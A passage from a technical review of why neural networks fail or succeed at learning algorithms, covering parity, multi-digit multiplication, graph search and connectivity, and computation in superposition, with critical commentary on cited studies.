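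The recorded steps also contain information missing from the original task. For parity, the final answer is one bit, while the record gives the running parity at every position. In the relative sequential program, the compiler has already supplied the attention, and the ReLU network only has to learn a function of four yes-or-no variables, with about 16 possible inputs, so it would be surprising if training failed. The 100% score shows that the learned rule stays accurate over many repetitions, but it provides little evidence about how hard it would be to discover the rule from answers alone.

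Weaker hints may be enough. One study of multiplication adds labels only for running sums. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (Fan, Du and colleagues, 2024) trains networks on parity, copying and addition without any labels for intermediate values. The only hint is how many times to repeat the network's block of layers, which for parity is the number of bits. The same block must then give the right answer after five repetitions on five-bit strings and after six on six-bit strings, which favours a step that works at any length. The networks extended well to longer inputs, so at least part of what ordinary training lacks may be the number of steps rather than their content.

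## Multiplication: comparing a model that fails with one that succeeds

If an architecture fails to learn a task under one training procedure but succeeds under another, it can represent a solution, and researchers can compare the two networks to see what the failed one lacks. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for products of two four-digit numbers.

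Two transformers, each with 2 layers and 4 attention heads, were trained from scratch on the same 80,800 products. The first trained on answers alone and got about 1% of whole products right, even on its training examples. It got about 81% of individual digits right, which is an average of one and a half wrong digits per eight-digit answer. Extending training from 13 passes through the data (epochs) to 60 made no difference, and a network with 12 layers and 8 heads did no better. The second transformer also trained on written working, which was gradually removed. By the end it received only the two numbers, and it got all 1,000 test products right.

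### Removing the written steps

The second network was trained with implicit chain of thought, a method Bai and colleagues took from *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024). Every number is written units first, so for 12 × 34 the working is 84 + 063 (48 plus 360) and the answer is 804 (408). The network first learns to write both the working and the answer. Training then gradually removes symbols from the left of the working until only the answer remains. Once the 8 is removed, for example, the network has to continue from 4 + 063 without having written the 8. Bai and colleagues removed eight symbols per epoch, and their working also included running totals of the partial products.

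The method can fail too. Deng and colleagues used it to train GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model, to 99% accuracy on nine-digit numbers, but another run that differed only in its random seed failed. On seven-digit numbers, training did not converge when they dropped 16 symbols per epoch instead of eight. There is some theory to explain why the method works. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified transformer trained on a similar schedule learns large hidden parities from a polynomial number of examples.

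### The running value

Number the digits of a, b and their product c from the right, starting at 0. Long multiplication works through the columns in this order:

sₖ = sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k

vₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁

cₖ = vₖ mod 10, rₖ = ⌊vₖ/10⌋

Here sₖ is the sum of the digit products in column k, and rₖ is the carry out of that column. The running value vₖ determines both the answer digit and the next carry. For 45 × 89 = 4,005, the columns are as follows.

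| Column | Digit products | Carry in | Running value | Answer digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5×9 = 45 | 0 | 45 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 4×9 + 5×8 = 76 | 4 | 80 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 4×8 = 32 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | none | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Without the carry of 4 from column 0, the result would be 3,965, with three wrong digits. Bai and colleagues therefore say that answer digit k depends on every product aᵢbⱼ with i + j ≤ k, and call this a long-range dependency.

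That is true if the network has only the two numbers to work from. But it writes the answer starting from the units digit and reads each digit before predicting the next, so it doesn't need some of the products. In the example, the products in column 1 add up to 76 and the answer digit there is 0, so the carry in must have been 4. The network can work this out without multiplying 5 by 9.

For four-digit numbers, the previous answer digit and the products in columns k, k − 1 and k − 2 are always enough to find cₖ. The sum for column k − 2 gives the carry out of that column to within a few units, because no carry exceeds 35. The previous answer digit then determines the carry's last digit, as in the example.

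### How the successful network multiplies

The successful network collects digit pairs in two stages. In the first layer, the heads at each position attend to one or two pairs of digits and store the result at that position. When the network predicts an answer digit, heads in the second layer read the positions that hold the relevant pairs.

To compute c₂, the second layer reads several positions, including b₀, b₂ and c₀. The first layer has stored the pair a₂b₀ at b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂ at b₂, and a₁b₀ and a₀b₁ at c₀. Bai and colleagues were less sure how the network obtains a₀b₀, but they thought this product mattered little for c₂. The network may not need a₀b₀, because the other five products and the digit c₁ determine c₂.

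A head that attends to two digits outputs a weighted average of their vectors, not their product. The average is αA + (1 − α)B, where A and B are the vectors and α is the share of attention on the first digit. The outputs for all pairs of digits form a Minkowski sum, the set of all sums of one point from each of two sets. Plotted in three dimensions, they appear as clusters, one for each value of the first digit, and the points within each cluster are arranged like the clusters themselves. The small network that follows attention in each layer can then turn the position of a point into a product. Bai and colleagues describe their account as partial, and it doesn't explain in detail how the network multiplies, adds and carries.

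The network encodes a digit n largely with six functions: a constant, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10), cos(2πn/5), sin(2πn/5) and (−1)ⁿ. The last function separates even digits from odd ones, and the two before it arrange each group of five in a pentagon. These three functions together form a pentagonal prism, with digits that differ by 5 at matching corners of the two pentagons. Periodic functions like these suit a calculation that keeps only the last digit of a sum.

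The six functions account for a median of 84% of the variation in the digits' input vectors, 95% in the output weights of the small network that follows attention in the last layer, and 99% in the final layer's output. They would account for about 56% of the variation in random numbers, because the constant explains none and the other five cover five of the remaining nine dimensions. The periodic code is therefore clear in the final layer but less so at the input. Bai and colleagues also report a perfect fit after adding the remaining frequencies, but this is guaranteed because the resulting ten functions can fit any values for the ten digits.

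### What the failed network lacks

Two tests compare the networks. In the first, Bai and colleagues replaced one digit of a or b at random and measured how much the network's score for each answer digit changed. They used 1,000 examples for each combination of input and answer digit. In the successful network, the middle answer digits responded to the earlier input digits, as they should. In the failed network, many of these responses were missing.

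The second test used linear probes. For each of columns 2 to 6, a probe estimated the running value as a weighted sum of the network's internal values just after attention in the second layer. The probes were much more accurate on the successful network. A probe shows only that information is present in a particular form, not that the network uses it, so the digit-swapping test is better evidence about how the network computes the answer.

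Neither test explains why training failed. A network that gets the middle digits wrong must be missing or misusing something they depend on, so we should expect some difference between it and a network that succeeds. The missing prism is even weaker evidence. Bai and colleagues looked for it where the networks predict c₂ and saw no clear pattern in the failed network. But that network still learned to predict c₂, so a network can evidently get that digit right without the prism.

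The losses for individual digits show where training stopped making progress. The table compares these losses with two counts of digit products. The first count includes every product in the digit's own column and all lower columns. The second includes only the products that are enough to compute the digit when the previous answer digit is known.

| Answer digit | All products up to its column | Products that suffice | Training on answers alone |
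|---|---|---|---|
| c₀ | 1 | 1 | Learned early |
| c₁ | 3 | 3 | Learned early |
| c₂ | 6 | 5 | Learned later |
| c₃ | 10 | 9 | Not learned |
| c₄ | 13 | 10 | Not learned |
| c₅ | 15 | 9 | Not learned |
| c₆ | 16 | 6 | Not learned |
| c₇ | 16 | 3 | Learned early |

The second count fits the results better. The leading digit, c₇, depends on all 16 products but was among the first three digits learned. The network learned every digit for which five or fewer products are enough, and no others. The difficulty may therefore come from how many products the network has to combine rather than how far apart they are.

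### Adding the running value to the loss

Bai and colleagues then trained the 2-layer network without any written working but with an extra term in the loss. They attached a linear output to each of two heads in the second layer and trained it to predict the running value at every answer digit:

loss = usual loss + λ × mean of (predicted vₖ − vₖ)²

Accuracy rose to 99%. The network again learned c₀, c₁ and c₇ first, then c₂, c₃, c₄ and c₆, and finally c₅. It formed a similar pattern of storage and retrieval, along with a head that attended to all the digits up to the current column at once.

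The paper calls the extra term an inductive bias, meaning a built-in preference for certain solutions, and stresses that it uses no chain of thought. But the term supplies eight new labels per example, each containing a carry that the answer digit leaves out. These labels are a form of intermediate supervision, like the recorded steps of a compiled program but far less detailed. The result shows that this network can learn multiplication with these labels, but not that the answers alone were enough.

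The labels may help so much because each product affects the running value more clearly than it affects the answer's digits. Column 3 has four products. A product of two random digits is even three times out of four, so (−1) raised to that product averages ½. Averaging over three of the products therefore shrinks the effect of the fourth on whether the sum is even to (½)³, or 1/8. For the remainder after division by 5, the factor is 1/5 per product, so the effect shrinks to 1/125. The carry from column 2 weakens it further. The running value, by contrast, rises by one whenever a product rises by one, regardless of the others. The weak effect on the digits resembles the weak gradient signal that makes large parities hard to learn, though Bai and colleagues did not measure it.

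### A search failure, but not a proven local optimum

The comparison rules out three of the five possible causes of failure. The architecture can represent the solution, at least accurately enough to get 1,000 test products right. Ambiguous data cannot be the problem, because the failed network did not even fit its training examples. The objective does not favour the failed network either, because the successful network predicts nearly every answer digit correctly and so must have a far lower loss on the answers. The result is therefore a search failure.

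Bai and colleagues go further and say the failed network is stuck in a local optimum. At a local minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero and no small change to the weights lowers the loss. They show only that the loss stopped falling while the middle digits still received gradients. Those gradients could cancel out over the whole data set, but the paper doesn't check this. The loss can also stay flat while the weights move toward a solution, as happened with small hidden parities, and some networks learn only after a long delay.

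The search was also fairly narrow. For the failed network, the paper reports one learning rate (5 × 10⁻⁵) and no larger data set. Sixty epochs amount to fewer than five million examples, counting repeats.

The paper doesn't report a separate test of resuming answers-only training from the finished network, but the successful network's training schedule comes close to one. The working has about 46 symbols, and training removed eight per epoch, so none were left after about six epochs. The other seven epochs used answers alone, and the network finished with perfect accuracy. The solution therefore seems to be stable under answers-only training, even though that training did not find it from random weights. A harder test would change the solved weights slightly before resuming training on answers alone.

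### Answers alone in other experiments

Other researchers have trained networks to multiply from answers alone, with very different results. *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (Shen, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) trained a network the size of GPT-2 Small from random starting weights, and it learned five-digit multiplication. The training set mixed numbers of different lengths, padded with zeros to the same length. *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2024) got a similar result by adding easy examples in which one factor had a single digit. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (Satariyan, Cousin and Biau, 2026) returned to four-digit numbers and put a space between neighbouring digits.

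| Experiment | Network | Training data | Digits per factor | Whole products right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 2 or 12 layers | 80,800 examples | 4 | about 1% |
| Deng and colleagues | 12 layers, pretrained | 808,000 examples | 4 | 29% |
| Shen and colleagues | 12 layers | 300,000 examples of mixed length | 5 | 100% |
| Qiu and colleagues | 12 layers | No added easy examples | 5 | 8.7% |
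| Qiu and colleagues | 12 layers | Easy examples added | 5 | 99.9% |
| Qiu and colleagues | 2 layers | Easy examples added | 5 | 33.6% |
| Satariyan and colleagues | 6 layers | 1 million examples, no spaces | 4 | 1% |
| Satariyan and colleagues | 6 layers | 1 million examples, with spaces | 4 | 78%, 80% and 89% |

A transformer can therefore learn multiplication from answers alone. None of these experiments retrains the 2-layer network on four-digit numbers with better data, but Qiu and colleagues' 2-layer network got a third of the products right on a harder task. Bai and colleagues' claim that scaling does not help is also too strong. The 2-billion-parameter model they cite levels off at 95%, but smaller versions reached 80% and 90%, so size did help there.

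Easy examples seem to matter most. When Shen and colleagues trained on numbers of up to ten digits but left out single-digit factors, accuracy on four-digit products fell from 100% to zero. Examples with a single-digit factor may work partly as hidden supervision of intermediate steps, because a four-digit number times a single digit is one row of the working in long multiplication. Shen and colleagues also trained their network for much longer, on 90 million examples counting repeats, almost 20 times as many as the failed 2-layer network.

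The spaces add no labels or easier problems. They may help because each answer digit now has a position before it that is used only to predict that digit. Satariyan and colleagues have not tested this explanation, and their 1% comes from a single run. In the networks that learned, the vector at that position encodes the carry as an angle on a ring. For column 3, the team replaced this vector with one from another product that had nearly the same column sum but a different carry. When made shortly before the last layer, this replacement changed the answer digit to match the new carry in 84% of cases. Because the column sums were matched, the vector may hold the running value and not the carry alone.

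### Does the difficulty come from the layout?

In a March 2026 reply, *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei argues that the long-range dependency comes from writing the numbers in a line and processing them with a transformer. The paper works in binary and places each product aᵢbⱼ at row i, column j of a grid. At each step, values outside the first column move one row down and one column to the left. In the first column, each cell keeps its remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the next row. A cell's new value therefore depends only on its immediate neighbours.

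For 3 × 3, which is 11 × 11 in binary, the first column changes as follows.

| Step | Ones | Twos | Fours | Eights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In step 1, the second column's two 1s arrive. The next two steps only pass on carries, and the result is 1001, or 9.

Wei trained a neural cellular automaton, a small network that repeatedly applies the same rule to every cell and its neighbours. It had 321 parameters and learned from numbers of 2 to 6 bits. It made no errors on test numbers of up to 4,096 bits, and all ten random seeds succeeded. Wei gave the same grid to five other networks: three transformers (two with different position encodings and one with none), a recurrent-style network called Mamba, and a network that processes each cell separately. All five failed on longer numbers.

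According to Wei, all five architectures learned single steps perfectly and failed only when they had to repeat them. This can't be true of the network that processes each cell separately, because a cell's next value depends on its neighbours. The transformer without a position encoding has a similar problem, since it gives cells with equal values the same output unless something else reveals their positions. These two failures probably come from limits on what the networks can represent, so they aren't evidence of whether the other architectures can repeat a step they have learned.

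A smaller version of the automaton, with 81 parameters, learned the rule and generalised with three of ten seeds. An automaton of that size can therefore represent the rule, and training failed to find it in the other seven runs.

Wei's result does not show that answers alone are enough either. The grid supplies every digit product in advance, which is much of what the first layer of Bai and colleagues' network has to arrange. Training also supplies the correct next state of the whole grid, which is more detailed supervision than the running value. In any layout, the leading digit of 45 × 89 depends on the carry from the units. The grid lets that carry move one cell per step, so the number of steps grows with the length of the numbers. A 2-layer transformer does not have that many steps within a single prediction. Adding spaces between digits gives more direct evidence that layout matters,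 because the architecture and the labels stayed the same.

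## Graph search: how data and depth decide what is learned

Graph connectivity is the standard example of a problem that seems to need a long chain of steps but can be solved in a few layers. A graph is a set of vertices, some joined by edges. Two vertices are connected if a path of edges leads from one to the other, and their distance is the number of edges on the shortest path.

A simple method passes information along one more edge in each layer, so the number of layers it needs grows in proportion to the distance. Path merging needs fewer layers. Each vertex stores the set of vertices it is known to reach, and in each layer it adds the set stored by one of the farthest vertices in its own set. If every set extends r steps, the merged sets extend 2r steps.

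If edges can be followed in both directions, attention can make a vertex's set extend farther, because the vertex can copy from any vertex whose set overlaps with its own. Two sets that each extend r steps can overlap when their vertices are 2r apart, and the copied set extends another r steps, so the combined set can extend 3r steps.

In this example, ten vertices are numbered 1 to 10, and each is joined to the next. At the start, each vertex's set contains only that vertex and its neighbours. The table shows the farthest vertex in vertex 1's set.

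| | One edge per layer | Doubling | Tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After layer 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| After layer 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| After layer 3 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| After layer 4 | 6 | 10 | 10 |

In the last column, vertex 1 stores {1, 2, 3, 4} after one layer and vertex 7 stores {4, …, 10}. Both sets contain vertex 4, so vertex 1 can copy from vertex 7 in layer 2 and reach the end of the row. With L layers, doubling covers distances up to 2ᴸ and tripling up to 3ᴸ.

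### A transformer that learns path merging

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) tested whether training finds a method like this. Each input lists the edges of a directed graph without cycles, followed by a start vertex and a goal. The transformer has to name the next vertex on a path to the goal. An example's difficulty is its lookahead, the number of steps the network has to search. The lookahead is the length of the path to the goal or of the longest wrong branch, whichever is shorter, because the network can also find the answer by ruling out every wrong branch.

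They trained 6-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on 883 million freshly generated examples, with up to 41 vertices per graph. The networks differed only in their training graphs:

- Naive graphs have random edges, and their lookahead is usually 1 or 2.
- Star graphs have several chains leading out from the start, with the goal at the end of one.
- Balanced graphs have every lookahead up to 20 equally often, and their construction removes simple cues that would give away the answer.

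The network trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three kinds of graph. The one trained on naive graphs had low accuracy even at a lookahead of 5, which was rare in its training data. The one trained on star graphs did reasonably well on balanced graphs and less well on naive ones. All three networks had the same architecture, so the two weaker ones could have represented the solution that the best one learned.

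To find out how the successful network worked, Saparov and colleagues traced its computation backwards on individual inputs. In the last layer, they set one attention weight at a time to zero or to a large value, and marked it as important if the predicted vertex's score fell by more than a threshold. In earlier layers, they also checked whether the change affected later weights already marked as important. They then replaced vertex names and blanked out positions in the input to see what information made each important weight large or small. Linking these results shows which parts of the input had reached each position by each layer.

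The researchers counted an input as explained if every vertex on the path reached the final position through an unbroken series of merges. Almost all inputs met this criterion in the trained network, but not in one with random weights. The test discards attention operations that don't fit the hypothesis, so, as the paper acknowledges, it cannot rule out that the network also uses other cues on the same inputs.

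Many merges did not use the largest sets available, which helps explain why a network trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads up to 12 also solved 13 and 14 but nothing longer. Six layers are enough for a lookahead of 20, as the main network shows. But with lookaheads of 12 or less, the network can get every training example right without extending its sets as far as possible in each layer, so the data do not favour the version that searches farther.

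### Why larger graphs were harder

The next experiments used 8 layers, a hidden size of 16 and 236 million examples, with 14 random seeds for each graph size. As the graphs grew, the share of runs that learned the task fell almost to zero. Saparov and colleagues also varied model size on 31-vertex graphs, with four seeds per size. Larger models reached an early loss plateau sooner, but the time they took to get past it showed no clear pattern. The researchers conclude that larger models will not learn to search robustly.

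Too little depth is an unlikely cause. Six layers had handled a lookahead of 20, and with path merging two more layers could extend that to about 80. Width is harder to rule out, because the model must store larger sets for larger graphs and the hidden size stayed at 16. The experiment with larger models does not settle this, since it used 31-vertex graphs, which small models can sometimes learn. Enlarging the model on graphs where every small model had failed would have been more informative.

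If at least one of the 14 runs succeeded on a given graph size, the network can represent a solution for that size, and any failed runs were failures of training to find one. If none succeeded, the cause could be the network's width or its training. The training budget may also matter, since the 6-layer network learned 41-vertex graphs from almost four times as many examples in roughly the same number of steps.

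Writing out the search helped only partly. When the network had to predict the next vertex in a written depth-first search, three layers were enough at every graph size tested, but larger graphs were still harder to learn. On this task, larger models needed fewer examples but more total computation.

### Small changes to the task

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) studies a task that other researchers had used to argue that next-token prediction cannot teach planning. The model is given a star-shaped graph and has to write out the arm that ends at a given target. Only the first vertex after the centre requires a search. During training the model sees the correct earlier vertices, so it can find each later one by looking up a single edge. With ordinary training, the model learned this lookup but guessed the first vertex at random, even on graphs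 with only nine vertices.

A known construction shows that this type of model can represent the task. Frydenlund made it learnable by hiding some of the earlier correct vertices during training, or by replacing them with random ones. To predict a vertex in the middle of the arm, the model then has to work back several edges from the target, which is part of what it must do to find the first vertex. Training it to rank all the remaining vertices at each step also worked. The original training had therefore failed to find a solution that the model could represent, and the answers to the later steps had made that solution harder to find. The modified tasks still became harder to learn with more and longer arms.

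In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (Roy and Saparov, 2025), the input contains no edges. The network learns one fixed graph from examples of which pairs of vertices are connected, and is then tested on other pairs. Networks learned two-dimensional grids well, and larger ones did better. They struggled when 100 vertices were divided into ten separate chains, and increasing model size helped much less there.

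Roy and Saparov suggest that grids are easier than separate chains because grids need only a few coordinates per vertex to show which vertices it can reach, while chains need more. But two coordinates are enough for any number of chains. For example, the chain A → B → C can have coordinates (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), and D → E → F can have (4, −2), (5, −1), (6, 0). One vertex then leads to another exactly when neither coordinate decreases, as in a two-dimensional grid. The difficulty must therefore come from something else, perhaps the data. Ten chains of ten vertices contain only 450 connected pairs, compared with 2,925 in a 10 × 10 grid. That explanation would fit their finding that longer chains were easier to learn when the number of chains stayed the same.

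### A limit of 3ᴸ, and a shortcut

In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2026, first posted in October 2025), Ye, Fu and colleagues study both what a network can represent and what training finds. They trained 2-layer transformers on random 20-vertex graphs to predict which pairs of vertices are connected. The networks were almost perfect on new random graphs but failed on nearly every graph made of two separate ten-vertex chains. The longest distance in those chains is 9, or 3², so two layers should be enough.

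To explain this, they analysed a simplified transformer without softmax. Let A be a matrix with a 1 for every edge and a 1 for each vertex paired with itself. An entry of Aᵏ is positive exactly when the two vertices are at most k steps apart. The network starts with h = [I, A], where I is the identity matrix, and each layer appends

(1/n) ReLU(h W hᵀ) h

where n is the number of vertices and W holds the layer's weights. With W = I, the product hhᵀ is I + A². Multiplying it by h gives powers up to A³. The next layer reaches A⁹, and L layers reach A to the power 3ᴸ. The network is therefore correct on every graph whose diameter, the largest distance between connected vertices, is at most 3ᴸ.

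Ye and colleagues also prove a matching upper bound. For any non-negative weights, the network fails on some graph of diameter 3ᴸ + 1, provided the graph has enough vertices. The proof does not cover negative weights, but networks trained without that restriction had the same limit. They were reliable up to distance 9 with two layers and up to 27 with three. A standard 2-layer transformer was also reliable only up to distance 9.

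Within this limit, the training graphs determine which solution the network learns. If relabelling the vertices relabels each layer's output in the same way, the weights split into a part that computes powers of A and a part that ignores paths and gives a pair a high score if both vertices have many edges. This shortcut often works on random graphs, where vertices with many edges tend to be in the same large component, but it fails on two separate cliques (groups in which every vertex is joined to every other).

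The loss turns a pair's score z into a probability φ = 1 − e⁻ᶻ of being connected, leaving out a scaling constant. The slope of the loss with respect to z is 1 for a disconnected pair and 1 − 1/φ for a connected one. If a connected pair is within reach, the matrix powers might give it a score of 3, where the slope is only −0.05, so the pair has little effect on the weights. If a connected pair is too far apart, the matrix powers add nothing to its score and only the shortcut can raise it. At a score of 0.01, the slope for such a pair is −99.5. Disconnected pairs push the shortcut down, but each with a slope of only 1. A fairly small share of graphs beyond the limit can therefore keep training from removing the shortcut.

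Ye and colleagues then trained only on graphs within the limit. In a 1-layer network, the matrix-power part came to account for almost 100% of the squared weights. A standard 2-layer transformer trained on 20-vertex graphs with diameters up to 9 solved the two-chain graphs that the earlier one had failed to solve. Including a few graphs beyond the limit did no harm, but restricting the diameter too far did. When 1-layer networks were trained only on graphs with diameters up to 2, they solved the shorter test chains but not the longer ones.

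Here the objective favours another solution, which is one of the five causes of failure. No non-negative weights are correct on all the random graphs, so mixing the algorithm with the shortcut gives the lowest loss. More random graphs of the same kind would not fix this, but removing the ones the network cannot solve would. Adding layers would also make those graphs solvable, since three layers cover any distance in a 20-vertex graph, but the deeper networks failed on the chains too. According to the paper, this is because training also needs graphs close to the network's limit.

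### Repeating a trained layer

Researchers can make a looped transformer deeper after training by repeating its block of layers more times. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, trained one with three loops on graphs made of separate four-vertex paths. With six loops, the model was exactly right on two separate 16-vertex paths, but it made mistakes with fewer or more loops.

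Their block spreads a value from each vertex along the edges, and each loop triples the number of spreading steps. Let P be the matrix for one spreading step, N the number of vertices, and E the matrix whose entries are all 1/N. After t loops the network holds

E + γ^((3ᵗ − 1)/2) (P^(3ᵗ) − E)

where the weights matter only through the number γ. If γ = 1, this is exactly P^(3ᵗ), which separates connected from disconnected pairs once the values have spread far enough. If γ is below 1, the result drifts towards E, which treats every pair alike.

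The block can represent γ = 1, but Yang and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when γ is slightly smaller, unless the values have spread completely by the last training loop. The smaller γ hides part of the remaining error. The proof assumes linear attention and symmetric positive starting weights. If the factor in front of the graph's part is 0.99 after three loops, it falls to about 0.75 after six, 0.43 after seven and 0.08 after eight, so separate components start to look connected. As with the LSTM counters, an error too small to matter during training grows when the computation runs longer.

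### Breadth-first and depth-first search

Depth-first search gains less from this parallel work because each move depends on which vertices have already been visited. Breadth-first search visits all the neighbours of the current vertices at once, and Bellman–Ford works similarly but also tracks the shortest total edge length. Saldyt and Kambhampati compared all three in graph attention networks, where each vertex attends only to its neighbours. They trained the networks on graphs of up to 16 vertices and tested them on larger ones.

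| Labels for the steps | Breadth-first | Bellman–Ford | Depth-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full steps | 94.8% | 86.6% | 11.8% |
| Breadth-first steps listed one neighbour at a time | 92.9% | | |
| Depth-first steps without the stack, visit times or current edge | | | 11.7% |
| None | 98.7% | 90.1% | 16.5% |

*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* reported the same gap in 2022. Five kinds of network scored between 7% and 13% on depth-first search, while four of the five scored about 99% on breadth-first search.

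In the compiled versions of breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford, each vertex stores its own number, whether the search has reached it, and which vertex came before it. Bellman–Ford also stores a distance. Attention then picks the right neighbour. About 500 parameters are enough for a perfect score. Saldyt and Kambhampati trained networks of that size from 1,024 random starts. The best breadth-first network reached 99.6%. The best Bellman–Ford network reached 59.1%, or 88.8% after they changed the architecture to make edge lengths easier to use.

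The Bellman–Ford result is good evidence that training failed to find the algorithm, because the compiled weights fit in the modified network. The compiled programs are weaker evidence about larger graphs. They add a bias to the attention scores whose size depends on the number of vertices, so a network with this bias does not carry over to other graph sizes.

Even accurate networks did not follow the target algorithm closely. Their predictions of its intermediate steps were good at first and then went wrong, and their attention resembled the compiled attention only early on. When Saldyt and Kambhampati resumed training from the compiled weights, average accuracy fell to between 80% and 83%, with large differences between runs. They blame noise from small batches, among other things. They don't report whether the objective rose or fell, so other weights may also have scored better on it.

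### Are parallel algorithms easier to learn?

Saldyt and Kambhampati propose that gradient descent is best at learning algorithms in NC, the class of problems that many processors can solve in parallel in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input size. Breadth-first search is in NC, but depth-first search is thought not to be, at least when it has to try neighbours in a fixed order.

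The two controls in the table only partly rule out the simpler explanations that depth-first search has more steps or more complicated ones. The last row shows that a network can find the breadth-first answer without following the listed steps, so a longer list does not necessarily make the task sequential. The simplified depth-first labels are shorter because they omit the stack, but this also removes the record of where to go back to, which the algorithm needs.

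NC is also a class of problems, so whether a problem belongs to it doesn't depend on which program computes it. The paper describes the running-parity program that Shaw and colleagues compiled as inherently sequential, but parity itself is in NC, as is multiplication. Training often fails on both, so being in NC doesn't ensure that training will succeed. *Parallel Algorithms Align with Neural Execution* (2023) reached a similar view from its own experiments: an algorithm that wastes much of a network's parallel work can be harder to learn, but an efficient one isn't necessarily easy to learn.

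A problem also does not have to be in NC for training to succeed. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, trained a graph network on depth-first search with labels for every step. They forced each vertex and edge into one of a fixed set of states after each step and let each vertex read from only one neighbour at a time. The network trained on graphs with at most 16 vertices and made no errors on test graphs with up to 1,600. It runs for as many steps as the algorithm does, so it can carry out a sequential procedure.

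This result supports another explanation, in which small errors build up over a long search. Saldyt and Kambhampati's depth-first networks also worked until the graphs grew. They had step labels too, but nothing rounded their internal states. Rounding helped in a similar way in the modular arithmetic experiments of Altabaa, Chen and colleagues.

Saldyt and Kambhampati themselves offer two rival explanations. One is a "scalar bottleneck", in which the network has to keep crucial facts in single numbers within its vectors. Storing the stack for depth-first search this way may be especially hard. The other is that dense, imperfect solutions far outnumber sparse, exact ones. They have not tested either explanation separately, and both could be true alongside the parallel hypothesis.

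*Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues, 2026) proves that training can produce exact versions of all three algorithms. The networks learn the instructions for a single vertex rather than whole searches. The same trained rule then runs at every vertex, with its outputs rounded to 0 or 1 at each step. The proof requires infinitely wide networks, averaging over many of them, and a limit on the number of edges per vertex. It shows that nothing in depth-first search prevents gradient descent from learning its individual steps.

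### Learning depth-first search from written steps

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves a result for transformers that write out the search. The input lists the graph's edges, and the model writes one visited vertex at a time, including those it returns to when it backtracks.

Two layers are enough. The first copies information from each token to the next, so that a single token holds each edge and each earlier move. The second has a forward head and a backtracking head. The forward head gives a score of about c₁ to every vertex that the current one leads to, then cancels the score of any vertex already written. The backtracking head gives a smaller score, about c₂, to the vertex from which the search first reached the current one.

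Suppose vertex 1 leads to 2 and 3, and the model has written 1, 2, 1. The forward head finds 2 and 3 but cancels 2, so the model writes 3. Vertex 3 leads nowhere, so vertex 1 now has the highest score and the search returns to it. With a single layer, the product of the number of heads, the vector length and the numerical precision would have to grow in proportion to N² for N vertices. With two layers, this product grows only like N log N.

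The proof that training finds this solution covers a restricted procedure:

- The first layer is fixed in advance, and so are the parts of the second that determine what the heads copy. Training adjusts only what they attend to.
- Every training graph has the same shape, one vertex with several children at the end of a short chain, and the loss averages over all ways of numbering the vertices.
- The starting weights are small and symmetric, and training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps.

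Under these conditions, the error on every directed graph with N vertices tends to zero. In an experiment with 16 vertices, the trained attention eventually gave the right move in all 64,325 test situations. But if all the starting weights are equal, then under one common convention for the slope of ReLU at zero, the backtracking head never becomes active, so the same architecture trained on the same data fails to learn to backtrack.

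*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a related result for models trained to search trees with rewards for success instead of written examples. Training on trees of depth 1 teaches most of the search, but the model still tends not to move up after trying all the children of a vertex below the root, because no vertex below the root has children in a tree of depth 1. A second stage on trees of depth 2 teaches this move, and the search then works on deeper trees.

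These proofs do not resolve the trouble with larger graphs. Ma and Sojoudi train and test with the same number of vertices, and the constants in their bound depend on that number, so training time could still grow steeply with graph size. Saparov and colleagues trained every layer on a much wider range of graphs, and their transformers had more difficulty with written depth-first search as the graphs grew.

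## Computing more functions than neurons: a case where the loss decides

In graph search, the choice of training graphs decided whether the algorithm or a shortcut had the lower loss. The exponent in the loss can also decide which solution has the lower loss. The clearest example is a small network that has to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. It computes only half of them when trained on squared error, but approximates all of them when trained on the fourth power of the error.

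### Storing features and computing with them

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a text is in French. A layer with d neurons has only d perpendicular directions, but it can store more than d features if their directions are far enough apart and few features are active at once. Researchers call this superposition. For example, three directions at 120° to each other fit in a plane. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are both active with value 1, their readings are ½ instead of 1.

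That example stores three features in two dimensions, but it uses three ReLU units to recover them. Computation in superposition is harder, because the network has to compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives a construction for a network that computes more functions than it has neurons. The task is to compute the AND of every pair of m on/off inputs, at most s of which are on. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, ReLU(vᵢ + vⱼ − 1), which takes 4,950 neurons for 100 inputs. In the paper's construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it outputs zero unless at least two of its inputs are on. The average over all neurons that read both vᵢ and vⱼ then approximates their AND.

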